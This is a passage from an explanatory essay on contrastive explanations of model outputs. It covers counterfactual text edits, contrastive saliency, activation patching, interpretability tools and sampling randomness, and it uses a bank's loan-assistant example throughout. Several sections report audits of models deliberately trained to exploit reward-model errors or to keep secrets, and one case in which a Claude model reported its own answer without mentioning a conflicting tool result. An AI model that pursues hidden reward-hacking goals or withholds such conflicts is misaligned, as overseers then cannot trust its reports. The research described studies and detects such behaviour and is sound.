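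On film reviews, MiCE changed the classifier's output every time and altered about 17% of the words. On newsgroup topics, it succeeded in 99% of cases. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded in 92% to 95% of cases, depending on the labels used in training, and altered about a third of the words. The edited texts were about as fluent as the originals, which Ross and colleagues measured by how predictable the texts were to a language model. Training the editor halved the size of its edits to film reviews.

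The edits also suggest that the classifier had learned to rely more on numerical ratings than on the rest of the text. It switched one review full of praise from positive to negative when MiCE changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and left the praise alone. Across 902 very small edits, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE removed and inserted numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. A search limited to sensible-sounding reasons could have missed this, because few people asked why a review is positive would point to the number first.

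A text's classification usually has several true explanations, as with the loan. In 76 film reviews, a person's edit and MiCE's edit each changed the classifier's output. The human and MiCE edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the particular words that people had changed.

MiCE has practical drawbacks. It took about 15 seconds per review, and it cannot guarantee that an edit is minimal, even in the weak sense that no smaller part of the edit would have been enough to change the output. It also needs the classifier's gradients, which someone with only query access cannot get.

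### When the output is a text as well

Because a chatbot's reply has no label to flip, *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) instead uses a scoring function that compares the new reply with the old one. The method searches for the smallest edit to the prompt that brings this score up to a threshold. One of the paper's scoring functions measures how strongly the new reply contradicts the old one, and another measures how much less helpful it is. The user therefore has to specify the foil by choosing a scoring function.

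CELL needs only query access. Its simpler version, m-CELL, works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into pieces of one, two or three words.
2. Hide one piece, let a separate model write a replacement, and send the altered prompt to the chatbot. Do this for every piece.
3. Score each reply. If one passes the threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise keep the best alteration and repeat with the remaining pieces.

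The number of calls this takes grows quickly with the length of the prompt. A prompt of 300 single-word pieces could take 300 + 299 + 298 + ... calls, or 45,150 in all. The full version of CELL limits the number of calls. It starts from several altered prompts, tries a few further changes around each, discards the weaker half, and uses more of its remaining calls on the better ones. It also occasionally returns to the original prompt for fresh starting points. On long news articles, the number of calls levelled off as the articles grew longer.

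Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts with two Llama 3.1 models. It found a less helpful reply for 88% to 95% of prompts and a contradictory one for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. In one example, a chatbot was asked about "right-wing conservatism" and answered that political trends are complex. Deleting "right-wing" from the prompt produced a contradictory answer.

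They also compared CELL with asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the reply would contradict the original. Across seven temperature settings, CELL produced contradictions in 75% to 85% of cases and the baseline in 12% to 15%. The comparison favored CELL because it could try many prompts and search for a high score from the same kind of classifier that did the judging, while the baseline had one attempt.

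CELL also compares single replies, so some of its successes may be due to random sampling rather than the edit. This becomes more likely as a search tries more prompts. Goethals and colleagues compare probabilities instead, and they also let the investigator choose the unit of editing. Their method can hide words, sentences or whole documents, usually by replacing them with a row of underscores to show the model that something was there. Hiding the new policy document would be a natural test for the bank, but hiding text cannot reveal that an income figure was missing.

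### Asking the model for the edit

Language models can now write such edits themselves, which takes much less computation than a search. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and then classified the edited text. The tasks were classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

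The share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The models ranged from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, or roughly six doublings, so the smallest were very unreliable at identifying edits that would change their own answers. These models are now fairly old, and the trend cannot continue past 100%.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the models state the key reasons for their classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they flipped the answer less often. A reader who saw only the explanations would therefore have preferred these to the earlier ones, even though they were less accurate. Anyone who can query the model can test any edit by running the edited text and seeing whether the answer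 changes.

### Edits that nobody could make

A common complaint is that counterfactual edits require changes people cannot make. In the law school data, two Black students would have received an average predicted score only with a higher exam score and a different race, which is useless as advice. The usual response is to forbid such changes, and REASONX and several earlier tools let users do this.

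Forbidding impossible edits would be a mistake if the student wants to contest the prediction, because such an edit shows her the most important thing she could learn, that the network's prediction for her depends on her race. It may be best to run the search twice, once letting every feature vary, to find out what the decision depended on, and once varying only the features she can change.

Features that affect one another are a bigger problem. The applicant might reach an income of 37.5 by taking a new job, and a lender that also scores length of employment might then refuse her because she had just started. Wachter and colleagues admit that their method treats features as independent, but argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain to lay people. They also consider independence a reasonable assumption for someone checking her file for errors, since a typing error in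 one field does not alter the others. They also suggest edits that change career and income together.

This reply seems adequate as an explanation but weaker as advice. The lender's formula uses her income but not how she came by it, so it is true that 37.5 would have been enough in the decision already made. Whether she can reach 37.5 without changing anything else depends on her circumstances.

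In a deployed system, however, features can also affect one another. If the bank fills in the blank income field and replays the request, the assistant's search component may retrieve a different policy document. The reply could then change because of the figure, the document or both. The bank can separate these effects by replaying the edited form twice, once with the original document and once with whatever the search retrieves.

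### A second cause behind the first

In *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (2023), the philosopher Neil McDonnell describes a case that looks more damaging. A lender's system rejects an applicant, and the explanation is that her employment contract is too short. But the system learned from biased records and would have rejected her for her ethnicity anyway, so the explanation wrongly implies that a longer contract would get her the loan.

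He compares this to a familiar puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but without her throw, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Her throw makes no difference to whether the window breaks or stays whole, but it does make the window break at that moment rather than slightly later.

McDonnell recommends stating the contrast explicitly and asking what one would have to change to get the other outcome. An edit search does this. Changing the contract alone leaves the rejection in place, so the search has to change the ethnicity too, which reveals the second cause. An investigator who tests one possible cause at a time is more likely to miss one. If the bank's standing instructions and the new document both told the assistant to decline incomplete forms, removing the document would change nothing, and the investigator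 might wrongly rule it out as a cause. A step-by-step search like m-CELL could also struggle here, since no single change brings the output closer to the foil.

McDonnell adds that a good explanation should be robust, meaning that the effect would still follow if other circumstances varied somewhat. By that standard, the late-payment edit is more reliable than the income edit, although it is larger. At an income of 37.5 the applicant scores exactly 0, so she would be refused again if her income dropped at all. With no late payments she scores 0.2 and would still get the loan if her income fell to 25.

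Searching for edits does not always expose a hidden cause. Suppose the lender's formula also subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in the applicant's ethnic group, so she now scores −0.5. If the lender lets the search change only her income, it will correctly find that 42.5 would have been enough, but the result will not mention her ethnicity. As Wachter and colleagues warn, an edit that does not change race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. She could discover the penalty only by learning that an otherwise identical applicant from another group had been told that an income of 37.5 would have been enough.

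## What inside the model made the difference?

By searching for edits, the bank can learn that the new policy document changed the reply, but not how the model got from that document to a higher score for "declined". Anyone who has the model's weights can investigate this by working out how much each word of the input, or each part of the network, contributed to the score difference between the fact and the foil. The bank could do this if it ran an openly released model on its own servers, but only the supplier could if the bank rents the model.

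### Words that favour one answer over the other

Given the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". A saliency method explains such an output by scoring each input token's influence on it. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found that these methods often pick out the last word, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would have fitted it equally well. When they asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog", and when the alternative was "walking", it was "stop".

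They got these answers by a subtraction. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, $x_i$. Yin and Neubig take the gradient of the score difference with respect to those numbers:

$$g^*(x_i)=\nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t\mid x)-q(y_f\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the score, $y_t$ the fact and $y_f$ the foil. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the two gradients, so a token that raises both scores equally gets zero. One version of the method sums the absolute values of the entries in $g^*$, which gives the strength of a token's influence but not its direction. Another multiplies $g^*$ by the token's embedding, and the sign of the result indicates whether the token pushes the model toward the fact or the foil.

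A third version erases each token in turn and reruns the model, which takes longer but is easier to follow by hand. In the bank's case, suppose that erasing two pieces of the input has these effects on the two scores:

| Erased text | Change in "declined" | Change in "referred" | Plain saliency | Contrastive saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "loan application" | −3.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| A sentence in the new document | −0.6 | +0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

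The plain method makes "loan application" five times as important as the sentence. The contrastive method drops it.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on 12 kinds of sentence pairs in which a grammatical rule determines the correct word. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, "Katherine" rules out "himself". Contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than plain scores did, and plain scores did not always do better than random ones. But the test assumes that the model relies on the same words a grammarian would, which is part of what we want to find out.

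They also showed ten graduate students a text and two possible next words, and asked which one GPT-2 had predicted. Guessing would be right half the time. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Contrastive explanations raised their accuracy over non-contrastive ones from 64.0% to 65.6% with the gradient method, and from 63.1% to 64.6% with erasure. These gains were statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, students given contrastive explanations were right only about 52% of the time.

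### Why a masculine word and not a feminine one?

An Italian translation of the English sentence "I am curious" has to use either "curioso" (masculine) or "curiosa" (feminine). In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a recording lead a speech translation model to produce one form rather than the other. They hid small regions of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, and recorded how the probabilities of the two words changed.

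Simple subtraction failed here because they were working with probabilities. Imagine that "curiosa" has a probability of 0.9 and "curioso" 0.001, and that hiding part of the recording halves both. The choice of gender is unaffected, yet subtraction gives that part a score of (0.9 − 0.45) − (0.001 − 0.0005) = 0.4495, almost the same as the 0.45 it would get with no foil at all. Conti and colleagues therefore measured the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities:

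$$\text{saliency}=s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{after}},\qquad s=\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}}}$$

The share, $s$, is 0.999 both before and after hiding, so this part of the recording now scores zero. (For single tokens at temperature 1, the share depends only on the score difference, so subtracting scores instead of probabilities would also have avoided the problem.)

In tests of translation into French, maps made by subtraction had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that ignored the foil, compared with 0.33 for maps made by the new formula. Conti and colleagues then removed the regions that each method ranked highest. With subtraction, removing 2% of the recording left fewer than 20% of translations with either form of the word. With the new formula, more than 30% still had one of the forms after they removed 20% of the recording. Among translations that kept either form,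 removing the top 5% switched over 70% of feminine words to masculine, but the share of masculine words switched to feminine levelled off at about 30%.

They suspect, but did not test, that the masculine form is the model's default. If so, no sound in the recording triggers it, and removing sounds cannot undo it. The model would have produced the masculine form rather than the feminine because something was missing from the recording, and saliency methods can only score what is present.

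### Answers of more than one token

These methods compare two tokens, whereas most replies contain many. Suppose the bank's two possible letters begin "We have declined" and "We have referred", and each word is one token. The first two steps are identical and cancel. At the third, the model scores both verbs after exactly the same text. If two answers first part at step $k$, then at temperature 1

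$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fact})}{P(\text{foil})}=\bigl(z_{\text{fact},k}-z_{\text{foil},k}\bigr)+\sum_{i>k}\ln p(\text{fact}_i)-\sum_{j>k}\ln p(\text{foil}_j).$$

The bracketed term is an ordinary score difference, which an investigator can attribute to words or layers as before. The two sums cover the rest of each letter, and they are small if the verb almost completely determines the rest.

The comparison misleads when the two letters first differ only in wording. "Your application did not succeed" and "We have referred your application" differ from the first word, and the model may have begun with "Your" for reasons unrelated to the refusal. A better foil keeps the original wording up to the point of decision. A token can also be the start of a longer word. The Italian "professore" (masculine) begins "professoressa" (feminine), so Conti and colleagues count a word as complete only if the next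 token starts a new word or is a punctuation mark.

### Swapping states between two runs

Gradients only estimate what a change would do. Activation patching makes the change, inside the network. Suppose the score difference is 1.0 with the new policy document, as before, and −0.5 with the old one, which makes a referral the likelier reply. The bank's engineers then proceed as follows:

1. They run the request with the new document and save the activations. Researchers call this the clean run.
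2. They run it with the old document. This is the "corrupted" run, though nothing need be wrong with the document.
3. They run the old document again, but at the last token of the prompt they overwrite one layer's activations with the saved ones. The later layers continue from there.

If the score difference in the third run is 0.7, the share of the effect that this layer restores is

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{0.7-(-0.5)}{1.0-(-0.5)}=\frac{1.2}{1.5}=0.8.$$

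The model now favours "declined" by about 2 to 1, even though the old document is still in its input. The engineers can repeat the third step for other layers and tokens to map where the difference between the two documents affects the reply.

The shares need not add up to 1, because the next layer receives this layer's result and might also restore 80% or more. A share can also be negative or greater than 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for its version of the formula. For example, a layer could score 1.2 if another layer normally has the opposite effect.

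The choice of measure can change how important each part of the model appears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject. The last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured with probabilities, but only 1.22 with score differences. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure such as the score difference, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

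Patching needs a separate run for every place tested. *Conversations* (2025) describes a shortcut called attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the score difference. One backward pass is enough to estimate the effect of patching each place. These estimates are linear approximations, so it makes sense to check the few places that look important by actually patching them.

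### Naming what the activations represent

Even a large share for one layer leaves open what the layer's numbers represent. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find out. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_k a_k d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and $a_k$ is its strength. The method outputs a short list of active features. The list omits anything the dictionary does not capture, and it does not show how the features combine to produce a reply.

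The features also come unlabeled. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards an accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not a person can interpret them. Someone then has to label each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A label may fit those texts but describe only something that usually accompanies the real trigger.

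Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in an audit described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had secretly trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The agents had to find the cause of the model's odd habits, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help them. The autoencoders revealed a feature for one of the habits, putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that graders have errors worth exploiting. Researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented preliminary work on a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

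An attribution graph shows how features combine by linking them from input to output and estimating how strongly each one influences the next. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin". To test the graph's explanation of why the model gave that capital rather than another, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

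In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An attribution graph contained features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the question. These features influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did, so the model seems to have worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. Replaying the request with a tool that returned the correct answer would have shown only that the model gives 491 either way.

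The main weakness is that researchers usually draw the graph for a replacement, a second network that imitates the model but has readable parts. The replacement could produce the same outputs as the model through a different mechanism. Šekrst and Geld think swapping features reduces this worry, because the original model produces the altered answer, but the swapped features still belong to the replacement. Each graph also takes a lot of human effort, so nobody could make one for every refused applicant.

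### Asking a second model to read the activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". The researchers added the other model's activations at the placeholder positions as the oracle processed them. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks were to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, give a classification, or identify which words came before or after.

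They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle was usually wrong about the word, but it named it 21% of the time, a large improvement over the 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. On another model, which followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracle scored 59% against 52%.

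Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess, and that they answer even when their confidence is low. Oracles also do not explain the mechanism that led from an activation to an output. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that answers can be too vague to be false, and that an oracle may work out the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which reveals only what a reader could have inferred from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their own oracles' scores by as much as 10%. One of those oracles, asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, made up a theory about memorable brand names.

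*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" from an oracle is weak evidence too. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) looked for ways to measure confidence in an oracle's answers. They recommend having the oracle score each possible answer directly if an investigator can list the answers beforehand. The bank's engineers could do this with a list of suspected causes, though the list might not include the real one.

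### Turning activations into text and back

A question can put an answer into an oracle's mouth, so to speak. Natural-language autoencoders need no question. They consist of two models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into a few sentences of English, and a reconstructor that has to recover the activation from those sentences alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both on summaries that Claude wrote, then train them together to make the recovered activation as close as possible to the original. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

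$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat h$ is the recovered activation and $\bar h$ the average one. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect recovery 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The method has had some successes. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka" in the message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian replies. The researchers therefore suspected the training data, and they found foreign-language answers attached to prompts that somebody had translated into English. In the audit of the secretly trained Haiku model, agents with one of these autoencoders could find the root cause without seeing any training data.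 The result depended on the layer, since the texts from an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention the reward model.

However, the texts contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' texts were unsupported or contradicted by the source text, yet a reader who saw only the autoencoders' texts could classify the source correctly 79% to 86% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims might be true of the model's internal state, which can contain information that isn't in the source. But that is an unlikely explanation for a text that gave a singer three different wrong names when the source included the real one.

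Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes and not to trust single details. This advice is sound, but explaining a difference often depends on a detail, such as which of two policy documents the model followed. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one released reconstructor to compare rival descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the verbalizer's description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the description above versions with one claim falsified in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

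Šekrst and Geld argue that the training method allows a verbalizer's text to contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. They apply the same caution to an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. Odd answers became much more common. This shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs.

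The test that comes closest to a contrastive question is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the right option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and ran the model again to see whether the mark had made the difference. A judge then tried to work out from the autoencoder's text whether it had. Feeding the autoencoder more layers and earlier positions, and penalising false claims, improved results on most of their other tests but not on this one.

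They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite prompt-editing experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation-reading tools did not help predict the effect of an edit. This is plausible because an activation comes from a single run, while a contrastive question is also about a run that did not happen. Activation patching has an advantage because it starts from two runs.

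### From a component to a reason

Even if patching points to a component, the bank's engineers might be wrong to conclude that it explains the refusal. A network can have backup components, which contribute little in an ordinary run but take over when another part stops working. They are like Billy, whose rock would have broken the window if Suzy's had not. If the engineers run the model on the new document but replace the main component's activations with those from the old document's run, the backup may keep the score difference near 1.0, and the main component will look irrelevant.

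Patching in the other direction can catch this mistake. Restoring a component in the old-document run tests whether it is sufficient for the effect, while disrupting it in the new-document run tests whether it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that these tests are not interchangeable. A component with a backup can be sufficient without being necessary, and a component that works only in combination with another can be necessary without being sufficient. Disrupting suspected components together, as well as individually, helps distinguish these cases.

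Patching may also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns of this especially when experiments set a component's output to zero. Activations from another real run are less extreme, but one layer then reflects the new document while everything else reflects the old one, and perhaps no actual request would produce that mixture.

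Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the rhyme in a couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". They edited the verbalizer's text to be about a mouse and turned it back into an activation. Overwriting the model's state with this activation left the rhyme unchanged. Adding the difference between the activations for the edited and unedited text worked about half the time, though it produced some odd lines, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Overwriting did work consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the wrong choice of layer or a poor reconstruction, so it does not show that the model had no plan. Even a close reconstruction may not be enough, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that matching the activations of an alternative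 run may not reproduce its behaviour.

Even a sound patching result describes only an intermediate step between the document and the reply. The layer that restored 80% of the effect does the same calculation in both runs. Its state differs because the document differs, so by Lipton's condition the document is still the better answer for the applicant. The layer is of more interest to an engineer who wants to know how the document had its effect. The engineer's answer also holds only for this comparison. If the second run had a completed income field instead of the old document, a different layer might stand out.

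## Can an output drawn partly at random be explained?

The applicant could send the bank's assistant the same form twice and get "declined" today and "referred to an officer" tomorrow. The probability of "declined" is 0.73 with the new policy document and 0.38 with the old one, where the score difference is −0.5. Philosophers were arguing about whether such outcomes have explanations long before language models existed, using coins, urns and radioactive atoms as examples.

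### Chance and the word "rather"

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes two views that seem to conflict: we explain chance events all the time, yet we also think that chance means one thing happens rather than another for no reason. For Lewis, to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and chance events have causal histories too. The new document is part of the history of the applicant's refusal because it made the refusal likelier. But to explain why the applicant was declined rather than referred, we would have to cite a difference between that history and the one a referral would have had. If the draw was pure chance, the same form, document and scores would have come before a referral, so there is no difference to cite. Lewis adds that this is true whatever the probabilities, so even a refusal with a probability of 0.99 would have no contrastive explanation.

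Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this "an untenable compromise". If chance events can have explanations, he argues, so can contrasts between them. On his account, a factor is relevant to a contrast if it changes the probability of the fact, given that either the fact or the foil occurred:

$$P(\text{fact}\mid\text{factor, fact or foil})\neq P(\text{fact}\mid\text{fact or foil})$$

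Suppose the search component retrieves each document for half of all incomplete forms. The average probability of "declined" is then about 0.55. It is 0.73 when the assistant has the new document, so the document is relevant to why the assistant declined the applicant rather than referring her.

Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, thinks this condition is too easy to meet. The new document also changes the probability of a referral, from 0.45 to 0.27, so it would be equally relevant if the assistant had referred her. But nobody would say the assistant referred a customer because of a document that made referrals less likely. Sober therefore requires the cited cause to make the fact more probable than the foil. Under this rule, the new document explains "declined" but could not explain "referred".

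Sober's example is an urn of balls, 20% green and the rest red. If 1,000 draws produce 205 green balls and 795 red, the urn's contents explain why each red ball was red rather than green, but not why any green ball was green rather than red. They do explain why a green ball was green rather than purple. Similarly, the assistant's probabilities can explain why an unlikely referral was a referral rather than a soup recipe.

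Sober's rule seems too strict for someone asking about a risk. If a document raised the chance of a refusal from 0.1 to 0.4, a refusal would still be less likely than a referral, so under the rule the document would not explain the refusal, even though it quadrupled the applicant's risk. Sober accepts a similar result for paresis. He holds that syphilis does not explain why a patient developed paresis rather than staying free of it, because most patients with syphilis do not develop it.

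One could instead require only that the cause raise the fact's probability relative to the foil's. In Sober's counterexample, someone tosses a fair coin instead of one biased towards tails, and it lands heads. The choice of coin made heads more likely, but the coin's fairness does not explain why it landed heads rather than tails. Gijsbers's point that answers also need contrasts suggests a reply. "Because the coin was fair rather than biased towards tails" is at least a partial answer, and so is "because the assistant retrieved the new document rather than the old one".

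### Do likely outcomes have better explanations?

An older dispute concerns explaining an outcome without reference to a foil. Carl Hempel held that a probabilistic explanation has to make its outcome highly probable. Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon disagreed, and Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, supported them with the example of a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. It would be strange if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Hempel's requirement also makes it impossible to explain why the wheel halted at a particular red stop, even though it has to halt at one of them to land on red.

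Railton's alternative derives the outcome's probability from the laws and circumstances of the process, then adds that the outcome occurred. The bank would report the document, the scores and the two probabilities, followed by the reply. For a customer whom the assistant referred, only the reply in the report would be different.

Philosophers disagree about whether high probabilities explain outcomes better than low ones. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, agrees with Hempel that an explanation must make its outcome probable. Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that explanatory practice in statistical physics conflicts with the idea that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains. *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations* responds by pointing to biology, where theories won favour by giving outcomes correct probabilities,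 whether high or low.

For sampled text, correctness seems the better standard. Lowering the temperature makes "declined" more likely, but it doesn't help explain why the model scored it higher.

### The draw has causes too

Railton adds a condition that matters for software: an explanation of his kind is true only if the process is genuinely indeterministic. Computers usually sample with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. With everything else fixed, the seed determines the draw. Railton's model therefore does not strictly apply, and neither does Lewis's argument, because a referral would have had a different random number in its history. (Sober's rule survives, since he assumes that probabilities between 0 and 1 are compatible with an underlying determinism.)

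"Because the generator produced this number rather than that one" is then a true contrastive explanation. One of Lewis's examples suggests that such an explanation can be informative. Someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, and the answer is that it was a coincidence. That answer gives information about the causal history because it rules out a plot. The applicant would similarly learn that other customers with forms just like hers got referrals, and that it may be worth sending the form again.

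### Replaying the same draw

To find out what her particular run would have produced with the old document, the bank has to change the scores and keep the randomness fixed. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible by separating the two. For each token, the sampler draws a random number $g_i$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the token's score and chooses the largest sum:

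$$\text{token}=\arg\max_i\,(z_i+g_i),\qquad g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature is 1. At any other temperature $T$, the sampler first divides the scores by $T$.

| Run | "Declined" | "Referred" | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New document, the applicant's noise | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | Declined |
| New document, fresh noise | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | Referred |
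| Old document, the applicant's noise | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9 | Referred |

In the middle row, only the random draw changes. In the bottom row, the document changes but the random draw is the same as in the applicant's run, so this row can be used to answer the question about her run.

"Declined" wins whenever its lead in the scores is greater than the other reply's lead in the noise, which was 0.7 in her case. The difference between two independent Gumbel numbers is below $d$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. For a score difference of 1.0, this probability is 0.73, the same as softmax gives.

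*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method to generate alternative versions of whole texts. It treats the noise as the outside circumstances in a structural causal model, as used in Miller's definition. To save memory, it stores the random generator's state and recreates the noise when needed, instead of storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It puts a new target grade in the prompt and replays the noise behind a reference text to produce a text of a different standard that otherwise stays close to the original.

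### Other noise gives other answers

Gumbel noise is only one way to sample from a given set of probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that counterfactual analysis requires the exact causal mechanism, which the probabilities alone do not determine.

Suppose the bank's server instead lists the two replies with the more likely one first, draws a number between 0 and 1, and gives the first reply if the number is below that reply's probability, otherwise the second. With the new document, "declined" comes first at 0.73, and with the old one, "referred" comes first at 0.62. A customer whose number is 0.5 gets "declined" with the new document and "referred" with the old. But a customer whose number is 0.9 gets "referred" with the new document and "declined" with the old, even though the old document makes referrals more likely.

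Gumbel noise never does this, because it has a property called counterfactual stability: the output can switch only to an alternative that has become more likely relative to the original output. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* treats this as an advantage because it keeps the new text consistent with the old. That is a good reason to build a sampler this way, but it isn't evidence that the bank's sampler worked this way, which depends on the code the server was running.

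If the bank saved neither the noise nor the seed, it can still calculate a range for the share of customers declined with the new document who would have been referred with the old one. Of every 100 possible draws, about 73 give "declined" with the new document and about 62 give "referred" with the old. At least 35 draws must do both, since 73 + 62 − 100 = 35, and at most 62 can. The share is therefore between 48% (35/73) and 85% (62/73). Gumbel noise gives the lowest figure, the likelier-first list gives the highest, and drawing afresh for each document gives 62%.

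### Why a replay can fail even at temperature 0

A replay can give a different reply even at temperature 0, where the system always takes the top-scoring token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at this setting. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

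The variation comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, it calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of addition in the low-level routines, called kernels, depends on the batch's size. The applicant's scores therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time, which counts against the common explanation that the variation arises because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

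A tiny change matters when two scores are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought. Across its tests, token probabilities fluctuated about 5 to 11 times as much in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, as in FP16, which keeps more digits.

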